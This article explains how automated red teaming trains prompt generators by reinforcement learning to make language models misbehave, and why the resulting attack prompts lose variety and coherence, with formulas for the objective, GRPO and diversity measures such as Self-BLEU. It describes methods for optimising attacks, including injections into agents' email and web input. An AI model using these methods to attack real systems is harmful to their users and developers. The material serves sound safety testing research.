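# Loss of variety and coherence in prompts optimised to make language models misbehave, and the rewards proposed against it

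## How prompts are optimised to make a model misbehave

Red teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it produce harmful or faulty output, so that its developers can fix the fault before users encounter it. People first did this by hand. In automated red teaming, a second language model writes the inputs, and developers can train it by rewarding each input that draws a bad response. This training makes the inputs more effective, but it also tends to make them more alike and often less coherent. The second model may repeat a few wordings that work, or produce text that no person would write. Researchers have proposed several extra rewards to counter this loss, and their merits depend on what the basic training rewards.

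The optimisation uses three models. The *target model* is the one under test. The *prompt generator*, which many papers call the attacker or the red-team model, writes prompts for the target model. The *judge*, a classifier or another language model, gives the target model's response a numerical score for how harmful or faulty it is.

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind and New York University. Until then, developers had mostly paid people to write test prompts, which was expensive and limited how many faults they could find. DeepMind's summary of the work cites Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within 16 hours of its release in 2016. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind that users employed to provoke Tay into racist and sexual messages.

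Perez and colleagues targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the prompt generator, writing questions that might open a conversation. For the judge, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive remarks, using dialogues between chatbots and people trying to provoke them. They compared four ways of producing questions: sampling from the generator with a one-line instruction, adding earlier questions to that instruction as examples (with a preference for those that had worked), fine-tuning the generator on questions that had worked, and reinforcement learning. Most later work on trained prompt generators builds on the reinforcement learning method.

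### One training step

In an invented example, the target model answers visitors' questions for a town library, and the testers suspect that it agrees with whatever a visitor assumes about opening hours. The prompt generator receives a short instruction and writes, "You're open until nine on Sundays, aren't you?" The target model replies that the library is open until nine, although it is closed on Sundays. The judge has the true hours and gives the reply 0.9 on a scale of faultiness from 0 to 1. A training algorithm then adjusts the prompt generator's weights, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to write, so that it becomes slightly more likely to write this question again. The cycle then repeats. In the basic version, the target model's own weights do not change.

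Reinforcement learning trains the prompt generator with scores instead of correct prompts to copy. The generator writes a prompt, a judge scores the result, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The approach suits red teaming because it needs only the score. Perez and colleagues wanted a procedure that would work with any judge and any target model, including models whose internals the tester cannot inspect, and reinforcement learning does not require calculating how a small change in the prompt would change the score.

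Whether a score counts as high usually depends on the other scores in its group. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that has the generator make several attempts at the same test goal and compares their rewards. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment to the generator. If four questions to the library assistant score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the successful question gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. If all four score the same, the advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. This is one reason to prefer a graded judge to a pass-or-fail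 one, which gives four failures the same score even if one reply came close. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a graded score that separates partial engagement from a clear refusal.

More recent versions of this step are more elaborate but follow the same pattern. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt generator that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. The target model is often an agent in the middle of a task, such as reading email or browsing the web, and the generator may change one designated part of what the agent reads. It can test drafts on the target model before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject submissions that break the rules of the exercise, and these earn a reward of 0.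 After the judge scores the outcome, the algorithm updates the generator and the target model together, so that the target model learns to resist while the generator learns to succeed. Updating the two in alternation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, is called co-training.

### The basic objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write what the training tries to achieve in one line:

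$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z))\big], \quad z \sim \mathcal{D},\ x \sim \pi(\cdot|z),\ y \sim p(\cdot|x)$$

The prompt generator π receives an instruction z from a collection D and writes a prompt x, and the target model p writes a response y to that prompt. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", since language models choose words at random, with some words more likely than others, and the same instruction can yield many different prompts. R(y) is the judge's harm score for the response. E is the expected value, which is the average score over all these draws, and "max" over π means that training adjusts the generator to make this average as large as possible.

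The remaining term is a deduction. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which the prompt generator started. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x|z)\,\log\frac{\pi(x|z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|z)}$$

For each prompt, the fraction gives how many times more probable the prompt has become since training began. The formula averages the logarithm of that fraction over the prompts that the generator now writes. The result is zero if the generator still behaves exactly like the reference model, and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. If the generator now writes the same question every time, and the reference model would have written it once in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9. With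 β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.35, so a question that the judge scores at 0.9 receives a reward of about 0.55.

Papers give two reasons for this KL penalty, one about variety and one about coherence. Perez and colleagues added it to keep the generator from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. Hong and colleagues describe it as the usual way to keep prompts close to natural language rather than gibberish. A single weight sets the penalty's strength for both purposes. Perez and colleagues gave the penalty a weight α between 0 and 1 and the reward-seeking part of the training a weight of 1 − α. They tried α at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, knowing that a lower value would increase reward but reduce variety.

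### What the reward covers

The simplest R is a safety score with its sign flipped. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, every judge returns a compliance score c between 0 and 1, and a lower c means a more successful attack. The generator can be rewarded with −c or 1 − c, which differ by a constant and so favour the same prompts. Co-training uses one score to reward the generator and the target model in opposite directions. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the prompt generator the harm score A and the target model 1 − A on adversarial test goals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) likewise treats the exchange as a zero-sum contest over whether the response is harmful.

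Judges have become more flexible since 2022, when the judge was a single classifier for offensive language. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues write a separate yes-or-no question for each test goal. The reward is the probability that a language model answers yes. For unsafe content, they average this probability with the score of a general moderation classifier. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) extends the idea to goals that were not in the generator's training.

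R(y) depends only on the response, however refined the judge is. If the scrambled prompt "Sunday nine open nine yes confirm" draws the same false reply from the library assistant as the polite question did, both prompts receive 0.9. The thousandth copy of the polite question also scores as much as the first. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a generator trained on such a score gets no direct feedback on its own writing, so they add a second score for the prompt's coherence and faithfulness to the test goal. Hong and colleagues note that neither R nor the KL penalty gives the generator any incentive to write a prompt it has not written before.

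In actual systems, the reward also depends slightly on the prompt. The classifier of Perez and colleagues took the question as input along with the reply, because a remark can be offensive in one context and innocent in another. Any generated prompt without a question mark received a fixed reward of −3. Both rules apply to each prompt separately, so neither penalises a repeated question.

The phrase "a simple negative penalty" can refer either to the flipped safety score, which is the entire reward and drives the search for harmful responses, or to a deduction from an existing reward, such as the KL penalty, which restrains the search. Someone who blames a negative penalty for making prompts too similar probably means the flipped score, while someone who proposes one as a fix means a deduction.

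### Success rate

Prompt generators are usually evaluated by their success rate, the share of attempts for which the judge finds a problematic response. Papers differ in what they count as an attempt. Perez and colleagues counted individual replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted test goals, as did Wallace and colleagues in one of their experiments, where a test case counted as a success if at least one of several attacks on it worked.

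Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much an attack's measured success rate can depend on the number of responses sampled. They re-examine a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%. The 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge.

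Errors by the judge also distort the measured success rate. In an example from the same paper, two target models each fail on half of the prompts and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable responses. For the second model, it catches 76% of the real failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable responses. A prompt generator trained against such a judge is also rewarded for the false alarms.

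### Why testers want many different prompts

A generator can reach a success rate of 100% by finding one reliable prompt and writing nothing else, but testers learn little from this. If a thousand prompts all lead the library assistant to confirm the wrong Sunday hours, the testers have found only one fault. The assistant may also invent book titles or misquote the fines, and none of those prompts would reveal it.

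The prompts a method misses matter because a model's faults are fairly independent of each other. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, a model may refuse to help with hijacking a car but not with laundering money, or the reverse. Hong and colleagues therefore describe the ideal method as one that finds every prompt capable of drawing an unwanted response. No method does this, and a narrow set of prompts leaves the target model largely untested, however often those prompts succeed. Perez and colleagues point out that an outside adversary needs only one attack that works, whereas the developers have to defend against all of them.

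The remedies that Perez and colleagues list include blocking phrases that recur in harmful output, removing offensive passages from the training data, adding an example of good behaviour to the target model's instructions, and training the model to make its original bad response less likely. All of these start from a failure already found. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in that set and remain vulnerable to an adversary who changes approach. They therefore want a generator that can produce different types of attack even for the same goal.

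Perez and colleagues wanted their test prompts to be varied but also coherent, meaning well-formed natural language, because a nonsensical string of characters may break a model without revealing much about the failures that ordinary users will meet. Coherence can be checked one prompt at a time, but variety has to be measured across the whole set. Perez and colleagues, and later Hong and colleagues, measured it with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words each text shares with the others.

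## Measuring variety by n-gram overlap

Self-BLEU measures how much wording a set of texts shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Tell me a story" contains three 2-grams, or bigrams ("tell me", "me a" and "a story"), and two 3-grams.

Suppose that a generator writes three prompts for a storytelling assistant:

- tell me a story about a dragon
- tell me a story about a wizard
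- what rhymes with orange

Five of the dragon prompt's six bigrams, all except "a dragon", also occur in the wizard prompt. The wizard prompt likewise shares five of its six bigrams, and the rhyme prompt shares none of its three. The overlaps are 5/6, 5/6 and 0, with a mean of about 0.56. If the generator replaced the rhyme prompt with "tell me a story about a pirate", the mean would rise to 0.83.

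### BLEU

The full measure uses the arithmetic of an automatic method for grading machine translations, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed in *Bleu*. A second paper from that year, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explains the reasoning. The machine's translation is the candidate, and one or more human translations of the same text are the references. The more n-grams the candidate shares with the references, the higher its score.

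A plain count of shared words has a loophole. The candidate "a a a a" would score 4/4 against the dragon prompt, because each of its words occurs there. BLEU closes the loophole by clipping: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. The word "a" occurs twice in the dragon prompt, so the score falls to 2/4. For a candidate x and a set of references X, the clipped n-gram precision is

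$$p_n(x, X) = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_x(g),\ \max_{r \in X} c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_x(g)}$$

Here g runs over the different n-grams in x, and c_x(g) is the number of times that g occurs in x.

Very short candidates need a separate rule. Every word and bigram in "about a" also occurs in the dragon prompt, so this fragment has perfect precision. BLEU therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty:

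$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge \ell \\ e^{\,1 - \ell/c} & \text{if } c < \ell \end{cases}$$

The candidate has c words, and ℓ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. For a two-word fragment and a seven-word reference, the penalty is e to the power −2.5, or about 0.08. BLEU then combines the precisions for all n-gram lengths up to N by taking their geometric mean, which is the Nth root of their product:

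$$\text{BLEU}_N(x, X) = BP \cdot \Big(\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n(x, X)\Big)^{1/N}$$

Papineni and colleagues set N to 4. Against the wizard prompt, the dragon prompt has precisions of 6/7 for single words, 5/6 for bigrams, 4/5 for 3-grams and 3/4 for 4-grams. Their product is 3/7, whose fourth root is about 0.81. The prompts are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty.

The geometric mean is a problem for short texts, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. "What rhymes with orange" and "what rhymes with purple" share three of their four words. But each has only one 4-gram, and the two differ, so BLEU with N = 4 is 0. Papineni and colleagues pooled their counts over a whole test collection, which makes zeros rare. Self-BLEU scores texts one at a time, and many programs replace the zeros with small positive numbers, so two programs can give different values for the same short prompts.

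### Self-BLEU

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, adapted BLEU to measure variety. They were comparing generative adversarial networks, in which a text generator learns by trying to fool a second network that separates its output from real text. Such generators often collapse into producing a few very similar sentences, and Zhu and colleagues knew of no good measure of this. They proposed using each generated text in turn as the candidate, with all the other generated texts as its references, and averaging the scores. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it for a set S:

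$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\ S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high Self-BLEU means that the texts resemble one another, which is undesirable when the goal is variety, whereas a high BLEU is desirable in translation. Many papers therefore report one minus Self-BLEU as their variety score.

Papers usually set N to 2, 3, 4 and 5, and either list the four results or average them. For the dragon, wizard and rhyme prompts, the results are 0.56, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.52. Scores can vary much more with N in real collections. When Zhu and colleagues trained six generators on photo captions, Self-BLEU ranged only from 0.916 to 0.966 with N = 2, but from 0.408 for an ordinary language model to 0.780 for the network LeakGAN with N = 5. Captions share many everyday bigrams, so short n-grams barely separated the generators, while longer ones picked up repeated phrasing. A Self-BLEU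 of 0.9 therefore doesn't by itself show a lack of variety, and should be compared with scores for the same N on the same kind of text.

### Sets of different sizes

Self-BLEU also depends on how many texts are in the set, because each additional text is one more chance to find a match. For example, a generator might pick at random from fifty fixed questions, no two of which share any wording. In a sample of five, a given question has about an 8% chance of appearing again, so Self-BLEU averages about 0.08. In a sample of 100 from the same generator, the chance is 86% and Self-BLEU averages about 0.86.

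This matters in red teaming because methods find different numbers of successful prompts. A method that found more would look less varied for that reason alone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, deal with the problem by comparing subsets of a fixed size k:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}(V) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[\text{Self-BLEU}(W)\big]$$

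where W is a random subset of k texts from the full set V. Earlier work, including that of Perez and colleagues, drew one such subset from each method's prompts. Lee and colleagues average over 100 subsets, which makes the estimate less dependent on a lucky draw.

The correction does not specify k, and the score depends on it. With k = 100, the generator with fifty questions scores about 0.86 whether it has written a thousand prompts or a hundred thousand. With k = 5, it scores about 0.08, which makes it seem highly varied. Small subsets reveal only severe repetition, and results with different k are not comparable. Older papers did not always report the number of texts. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) uses 1,000 sentences and notes that *Texygen* does not make clear how many it used.

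Sampling also saves computing time. A full Self-BLEU compares each text with all the others, so the work grows with the square of the number of texts. In one experiment, Hong and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts per method, which would have required nearly ten billion comparisons for each method. A hundred subsets of 100 prompts each require about one million.

### Counting only the prompts that work

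Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions for the library assistant. The assistant correctly answers 900 very different questions but gives a false reply to the other 100, which are near copies of the question about Sunday hours. The whole set would score as varied on Self-BLEU, even though the testers have found only one fault.

Hong and colleagues therefore measure variety only among prompts whose responses reach a harm threshold τ:

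$$\mathcal{X}_\tau = \{x_i : R(y_i) \ge \tau\}$$

They sample 100 subsets of 100 prompts from this set and compute one minus Self-BLEU for each, averaged over N from 2 to 5. (Their printed formula adds the four values, but the text describes an average.) They repeat the calculation at many thresholds to get a curve for each method, so the results don't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. Lee and colleagues likewise keep only the prompts with offensive responses.

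The score does not reflect how many prompts passed the filter. A method with 120 successes and one with 40,000 both contribute subsets of 100, and the smaller collection may well score higher. Hong and colleagues found a similar case when testing a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. A generator trained on the basic objective scored well for variety of meaning, but few of its prompts passed thresholds between 0.2 and 0.9, and they did not consider such a generator effective.

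Their evaluation also covers every prompt written during training. A generator that explored widely at first and settled on one wording near the end can still score well, because its early successes remain in the set. This is a fair way to judge the collection the testers keep, but checking whether the generator has collapsed by the end requires a fresh sample from the final model.

### Hard cases

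The most obvious difficulty is that n-gram overlap misses paraphrases. "You're open until nine on Sundays, right" and "so the library closes at 21:00 this weekend" share no words, so a set of just these two prompts has a Self-BLEU of 0, the best possible result, although both test whether the assistant accepts the same false assumption. A generator that keeps rewording one test can therefore score as well as one that produces many different tests.

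Self-BLEU detects a shared template better when the template makes up more of each prompt. It registers the repetition in the dragon and wizard prompts because the fixed part is most of the text. But if a generator opens every prompt with the same four words and follows them with 36 words that it never reuses, only three of each prompt's 39 bigrams recur, or about 8%. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, records the first four words of every prompt and tracks the most common opening separately. Prompts that share a template can still test different things. "What is the fine for a late book" and "what is the fine for a torn book" differ by one word, but the assistant may know one fine and invent the other.

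A generator that strings words together at random, by contrast, gets an excellent score, because a prompt like "Purple until fines the nine Sunday" is unlikely to share a bigram with anything else in the set. The harm threshold removes such prompts only when they fail, so a scrambled prompt that works, like the earlier one about Sunday hours, still raises the measured variety.

Self-BLEU means little on its own, because a low value can come from a wide range of good test questions, from one question in many wordings, or from nonsense. Readers also need to know how many prompts in the same set succeeded and how coherent they were. Hong and colleagues, in their tests on instruction-following models, used a public classifier that separates ordinary sentences from noise, word salad and milder gibberish. Tava's validity check is much looser. It accepts any prompt that has between 20 and 1,499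 characters and does not begin with a stock refusal, so a scrambled sentence of the right length could pass.

### Distance in meaning

Embedding distance addresses the paraphrase problem. A sentence encoder, a model trained to represent texts as lists of numbers called vectors, places texts with similar meanings close together. If φ(x) is the vector for text x, the distance between two texts is

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

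The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Researchers usually average the distance over all pairs in a set. The two questions about Sunday closing should be close together, and the question about fines should be further away.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested how well such measures detect differences in meaning. They asked people to write five responses to the same text, as different as possible in content and structure. The same people then rephrased one of their responses five times. Both sets varied in wording, but only the first varied in content. In one example, the question is what someone missed in the first twenty minutes. The rephrased answers all amount to "not much", while the varied ones range from "everything" to asking why the person cares.

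A good measure of content should separate the two kinds of set. Tevet and Berant looked for the single cutoff on each measure that classified the most sets correctly. Guessing would be right half the time. They used 200 sets for each of three tasks:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Sentence completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 90% | 79% | 81% |
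| Human ratings of variety | 95% | 81% | 89% |

They did not test Self-BLEU. The first row gives the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number, averaged over n from 1 to 5. A second measure, which compares the n-gram counts of each pair of texts, did about equally well. Both gave nearly maximal scores to many sets of either kind, and Self-BLEU probably has the same weakness because it also counts shared n-grams. Embedding distance did much better, but human ratings beat it on every task. The texts were everyday replies and stories, so the size of the gap may differ for prompts written to provoke a model.

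A second experiment in the same paper varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. The n-gram measures tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did. For replies to online comments, the share of distinct n-grams had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature, against 0.81 for human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text. A red-teaming comparison at two different temperatures could therefore show a large improvement in Self-BLEU even if the content is little more varied.

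Human ratings of variety are imperfect. In pilot tests, people gave low variety ratings to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality separately and told them to ignore it when judging variety. Without that instruction, a human rater would underrate the variety of word salad, while an n-gram score for it would be too high. People also found it hard to judge more than ten texts at once, so human ratings can't be used for collections of thousands of prompts.

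Embedding distance has no natural scale, since each encoder spreads its vectors differently. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava therefore divides a trained generator's spread by its spread before training. The generator writes eight prompts for each of 26 test goals. For each goal b, Tava takes the mean distance between the valid prompts after training update u, written d_b(u), and computes

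$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_{b} d_b(u)}{\sum_{b} d_b(0)}$$

Attack diversity retention is 1 when the generator has kept its original spread and 0.75 when it has lost a quarter. Comparing prompts only within a goal is important because prompts about fines and prompts about opening hours differ in subject whatever the generator does. An average over all of them could hide that the generator uses one template for everything.

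A change in prompt length may shift the distances even if the strategies stay the same, so Tava added a version that compares pairs of similar average length, in three bands divided at 184 and 244 characters. The estimates are also noisy. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.15 to 0.19 wide on average, while the typical change from one update to the next was about 0.05, so a single dip or recovery in the curve is weak evidence of a real change.

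### Distance between sets of 3-grams

Wording can also be compared pair by pair. One common formula takes the set of 3-grams in each text and subtracts from 1 the share that the two sets have in common:

$$d_3(x, x') = 1 - \frac{|G_3(x) \cap G_3(x')|}{|G_3(x) \cup G_3(x')|}$$

The dragon and wizard prompts each have five 3-grams. Together they have six distinct 3-grams and share four of them, so their distance is 0.33. Each is at distance 1 from the rhyme prompt, so the mean over the three pairs is 0.78. For the same prompts, one minus Self-BLEU, averaged over N from 2 to 5, is about 0.46.

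The gap arises because one close match is enough to give a text a high BLEU, while an average over pairs dilutes that match among all the others. For example, a set of 100 prompts might consist of fifty unrelated questions, each written twice. Every prompt has an exact copy in the set, so Self-BLEU is 1, which suggests complete repetition. Only one in 99 pairs is a copy, so the mean 3-gram distance is 0.99, which suggests almost perfect variety. A reader could not tell from either figure that the set contains fifty different questions. The pairwise average does not drift as the set grows, but it can stay high despite a good deal of duplication. Embedding distance averaged over pairs has the same weakness.

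Tava also counts near-duplicates, defined as prompts for the same goal with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This helps detect copies, but such a high cutoff may miss several versions of one template, since a new ending can bring the similarity below 0.95.

### Counting strategies

Testers also care about tactics, which even a good measure of meaning may miss. Two prompts can be about the same book and use different tactics, such as a leading question and a role-play, or use the same tactic on different subjects. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, argue that measures based on words or embeddings may not capture differences in strategy. They label each prompt with one of 14 categories of harm and with a style, such as slang or role-play. The labels form a grid, and variety is measured by the number of filled cells, so paraphrases with the same labels count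 only once.

*PIPETTE* (2026), which concerns hidden instructions in material that AI agents read, reports that rewording a few strategies was enough to satisfy the terms meant to encourage variety in the training methods it examines. It calls the result strategy-level mode collapse.

Labels need someone to draw up the list and something to assign them. Tava uses seven short descriptions of strategies and gives each successful prompt the label of the nearest description in embedding space, or "Other" if none has a cosine similarity of at least 0.25. The method is cheap, but any error in the encoder affects the labels too. Tava then summarises the shares of the eight labels by their entropy, divided by the logarithm of 8:

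$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} q_i \ln q_i$$

where q_i is the share of prompts with label i. The result is 1 if all eight are equally common, 1/3 if the prompts split evenly between two, and 0 if they all have the same label. A generator that discovers a strategy absent from the list may get no credit for it, and a generator that narrows from twenty versions of role-play to one keeps the same score. Counting filled cells has a further drawback, since one successful prompt fills a cell as completely as a hundred do.

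Because these measures have different weaknesses, researchers can use one to check another. Tava includes 3-gram distance as a check on embedding distance, on the grounds that if embedding distance fell because of an artefact such as prompt length, a measure based on wording should stay near its starting value. But 3-gram distance could also stay steady while embedding distance fell if the generator kept finding new words for a shrinking number of ideas.

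## Why optimised prompts become alike

The basic objective gives a prompt generator no extra reward for finding more than one good prompt, and the usual training algorithms shift the generator towards whichever good prompt it happens to sample most. Together, these effects can reduce the variety of its prompts even when the judge scores every prompt correctly.

### One prompt reaches the maximum

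For simplicity, take a single instruction to the generator and leave out the KL penalty. If r(x) is the judge's average score for the target model's responses to prompt x, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x)$$

The generator is optimised to maximise the average score of its prompts, weighted by how often it writes each one. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a generator that writes only the best-scoring prompt reaches the maximum.

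J is linear in the probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from one prompt to another changes J by a hundredth of the difference between their scores, however common either prompt already is. Suppose a question about Sunday hours scores 0.9 against the library assistant, a question about a book that doesn't exist also scores 0.9, and a question about fines scores 0.6. A generator that writes only the Sunday question averages 0.9. One that divides its output equally between the Sunday and book questions also averages 0.9, although the testers learn about two faults instead of one. A generator that writes the Sunday question 80% of the time and each of the others 10% lets the testers learn about three faults, but its average drops to 0.87.

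This result is much older than language models. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a well-known consequence of judging behaviour by the expected sum of a numerical reward. At least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same situation, and most standard methods aim to converge to such a policy. The paper adds that converging this way is harmful when the reward imperfectly represents what people want, which is true of most judges. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) briefly proves the same result for choosing a single next token.

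The effect is even clearer when prompts are scored pass or fail. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, study language models that learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with a checker that accepts or rejects each solution. Their argument also applies to prompts that succeed or fail. Any generator that writes only successful prompts has an average score of 1, the maximum, whether it writes one prompt or a thousand different ones. The scores would differ only after developers fixed a fault. A generator that writes only the prompt exposing that fault would then drop to zero, while one that writes ten prompts equally often, each exposing a different fault, would keep 90% of its successes.

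When several prompts tie exactly for the highest score, a generator that varies among them is as optimal as one that repeats a single prompt. The objective alone therefore doesn't explain why training so often ends in collapse.

### How training breaks a tie

Lochab and colleagues attribute the rest of the process to random sampling. Imagine a generator that writes two equally successful questions, A and B, a quarter of the time each, and otherwise writes questions that fail. In a group of 16 attempts, it writes each four times on average, but the two counts match in only about 14% of groups. If A comes up five times and B three times, the algorithm gives A's probability five upward pushes and B's only three, because every success in the group has the same advantage. A will then probably lead in the next group as well.

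The expected change after one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}\Big] = \eta\, a\, K\,\big(\pi(A) - \pi(B)\big)$$

K is the number of attempts, a is the advantage of each success, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far an update moves the weights. If A and B are equally likely, the expected change is zero. If one is more likely, the gap between them grows on average, and a wider gap grows faster. Lochab and colleagues compare this to drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding more of whichever colours come out, so that early luck has lasting effects.

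A question stops appearing in the training data once its probability falls low enough. A question with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 8% of groups of 16. In the other groups it gets no reward, and its probability shrinks as the sampled successes become more likely. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at this stage if the generator learns only from its own current output.

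They checked the account in a simulation small enough to track every probability. It had 20 possible outputs, three of which counted as correct, and ran for 300 training steps. When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, each of the five runs concentrated on just one, which was the same output in three runs and a different one in each of the other two. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, all five runs concentrated on the one that started out most likely. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so a developer who watched only the success rate would not have noticed the loss of variety.

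The simulation gives each output its own adjustable number, whereas all the prompts a language model writes depend on the same weights. An update that favours one prompt therefore also favours others with similar wording or structure. This suggests that a real generator will settle on a pattern with many small variations more often than on one exact sentence. Because the weights are shared, a pattern that worked for one test goal can also spread to the others.

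*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also identifies loss of variety as a drawback of basic policy gradient methods, which directly reinforce whatever scored well. It finds that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step, reduces this loss.

### Rare successes in the group-relative update

GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail judge, the advantages depend only on the share s of attempts that succeed:

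$$a_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{s}}, \qquad a_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

For a group of 16 attempts at the same goal, this gives:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Early in training, when few prompts work, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26, so training reinforces only the wording that happened to succeed. With eight successes, each gets +1 whether the prompts use eight different ideas or repeat the same one, because the formula doesn't take their content into account.

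The situation reverses once nearly every prompt succeeds. Suppose a generator succeeds with a reliable pattern in 15 of 16 attempts and tries something new in the other. If the new prompt fails, its advantage is −3.87, a large penalty. If it works, all 16 scores are equal and its advantage is zero, so the generator gets no reward for trying something new.

### The first observation

Perez and colleagues saw prompts lose variety in 2022, in the first experiments with a trained prompt generator. They used an older algorithm than GRPO, with a KL penalty. They started reinforcement learning from a generator they had already fine-tuned on successful questions, then varied the weight of the penalty. They calculated Self-BLEU, which is higher when questions share more wording, by comparing each question with 1,000 others from the same source.

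| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Share of distinct 3-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a one-line instruction | 3.7% | 0.423 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 0.498 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 0.518 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 0.793 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 0.844 | 23.3% |
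| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 0.485 | 69.1% |

At the highest weight, the generator was about as effective and as varied as the human testers. At the lowest weight, its questions drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". These were all versions of the same question, which asked what someone would do if nobody could see them. The question is innocent and fluent, and it exposed a weakness in the chatbot, but a developer would need to see it only a few times.

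Most of the change came between penalty weights of 0.4 and 0.35, where success doubled and Self-BLEU rose from 0.52 to 0.79. The reward and penalty weights add up to 1, so the ratio of reward weight to penalty weight rose from 1.5 to about 1.9 over this step, and then to 2.3 at the lowest setting. Three settings are too few to show whether variety generally drops this abruptly.

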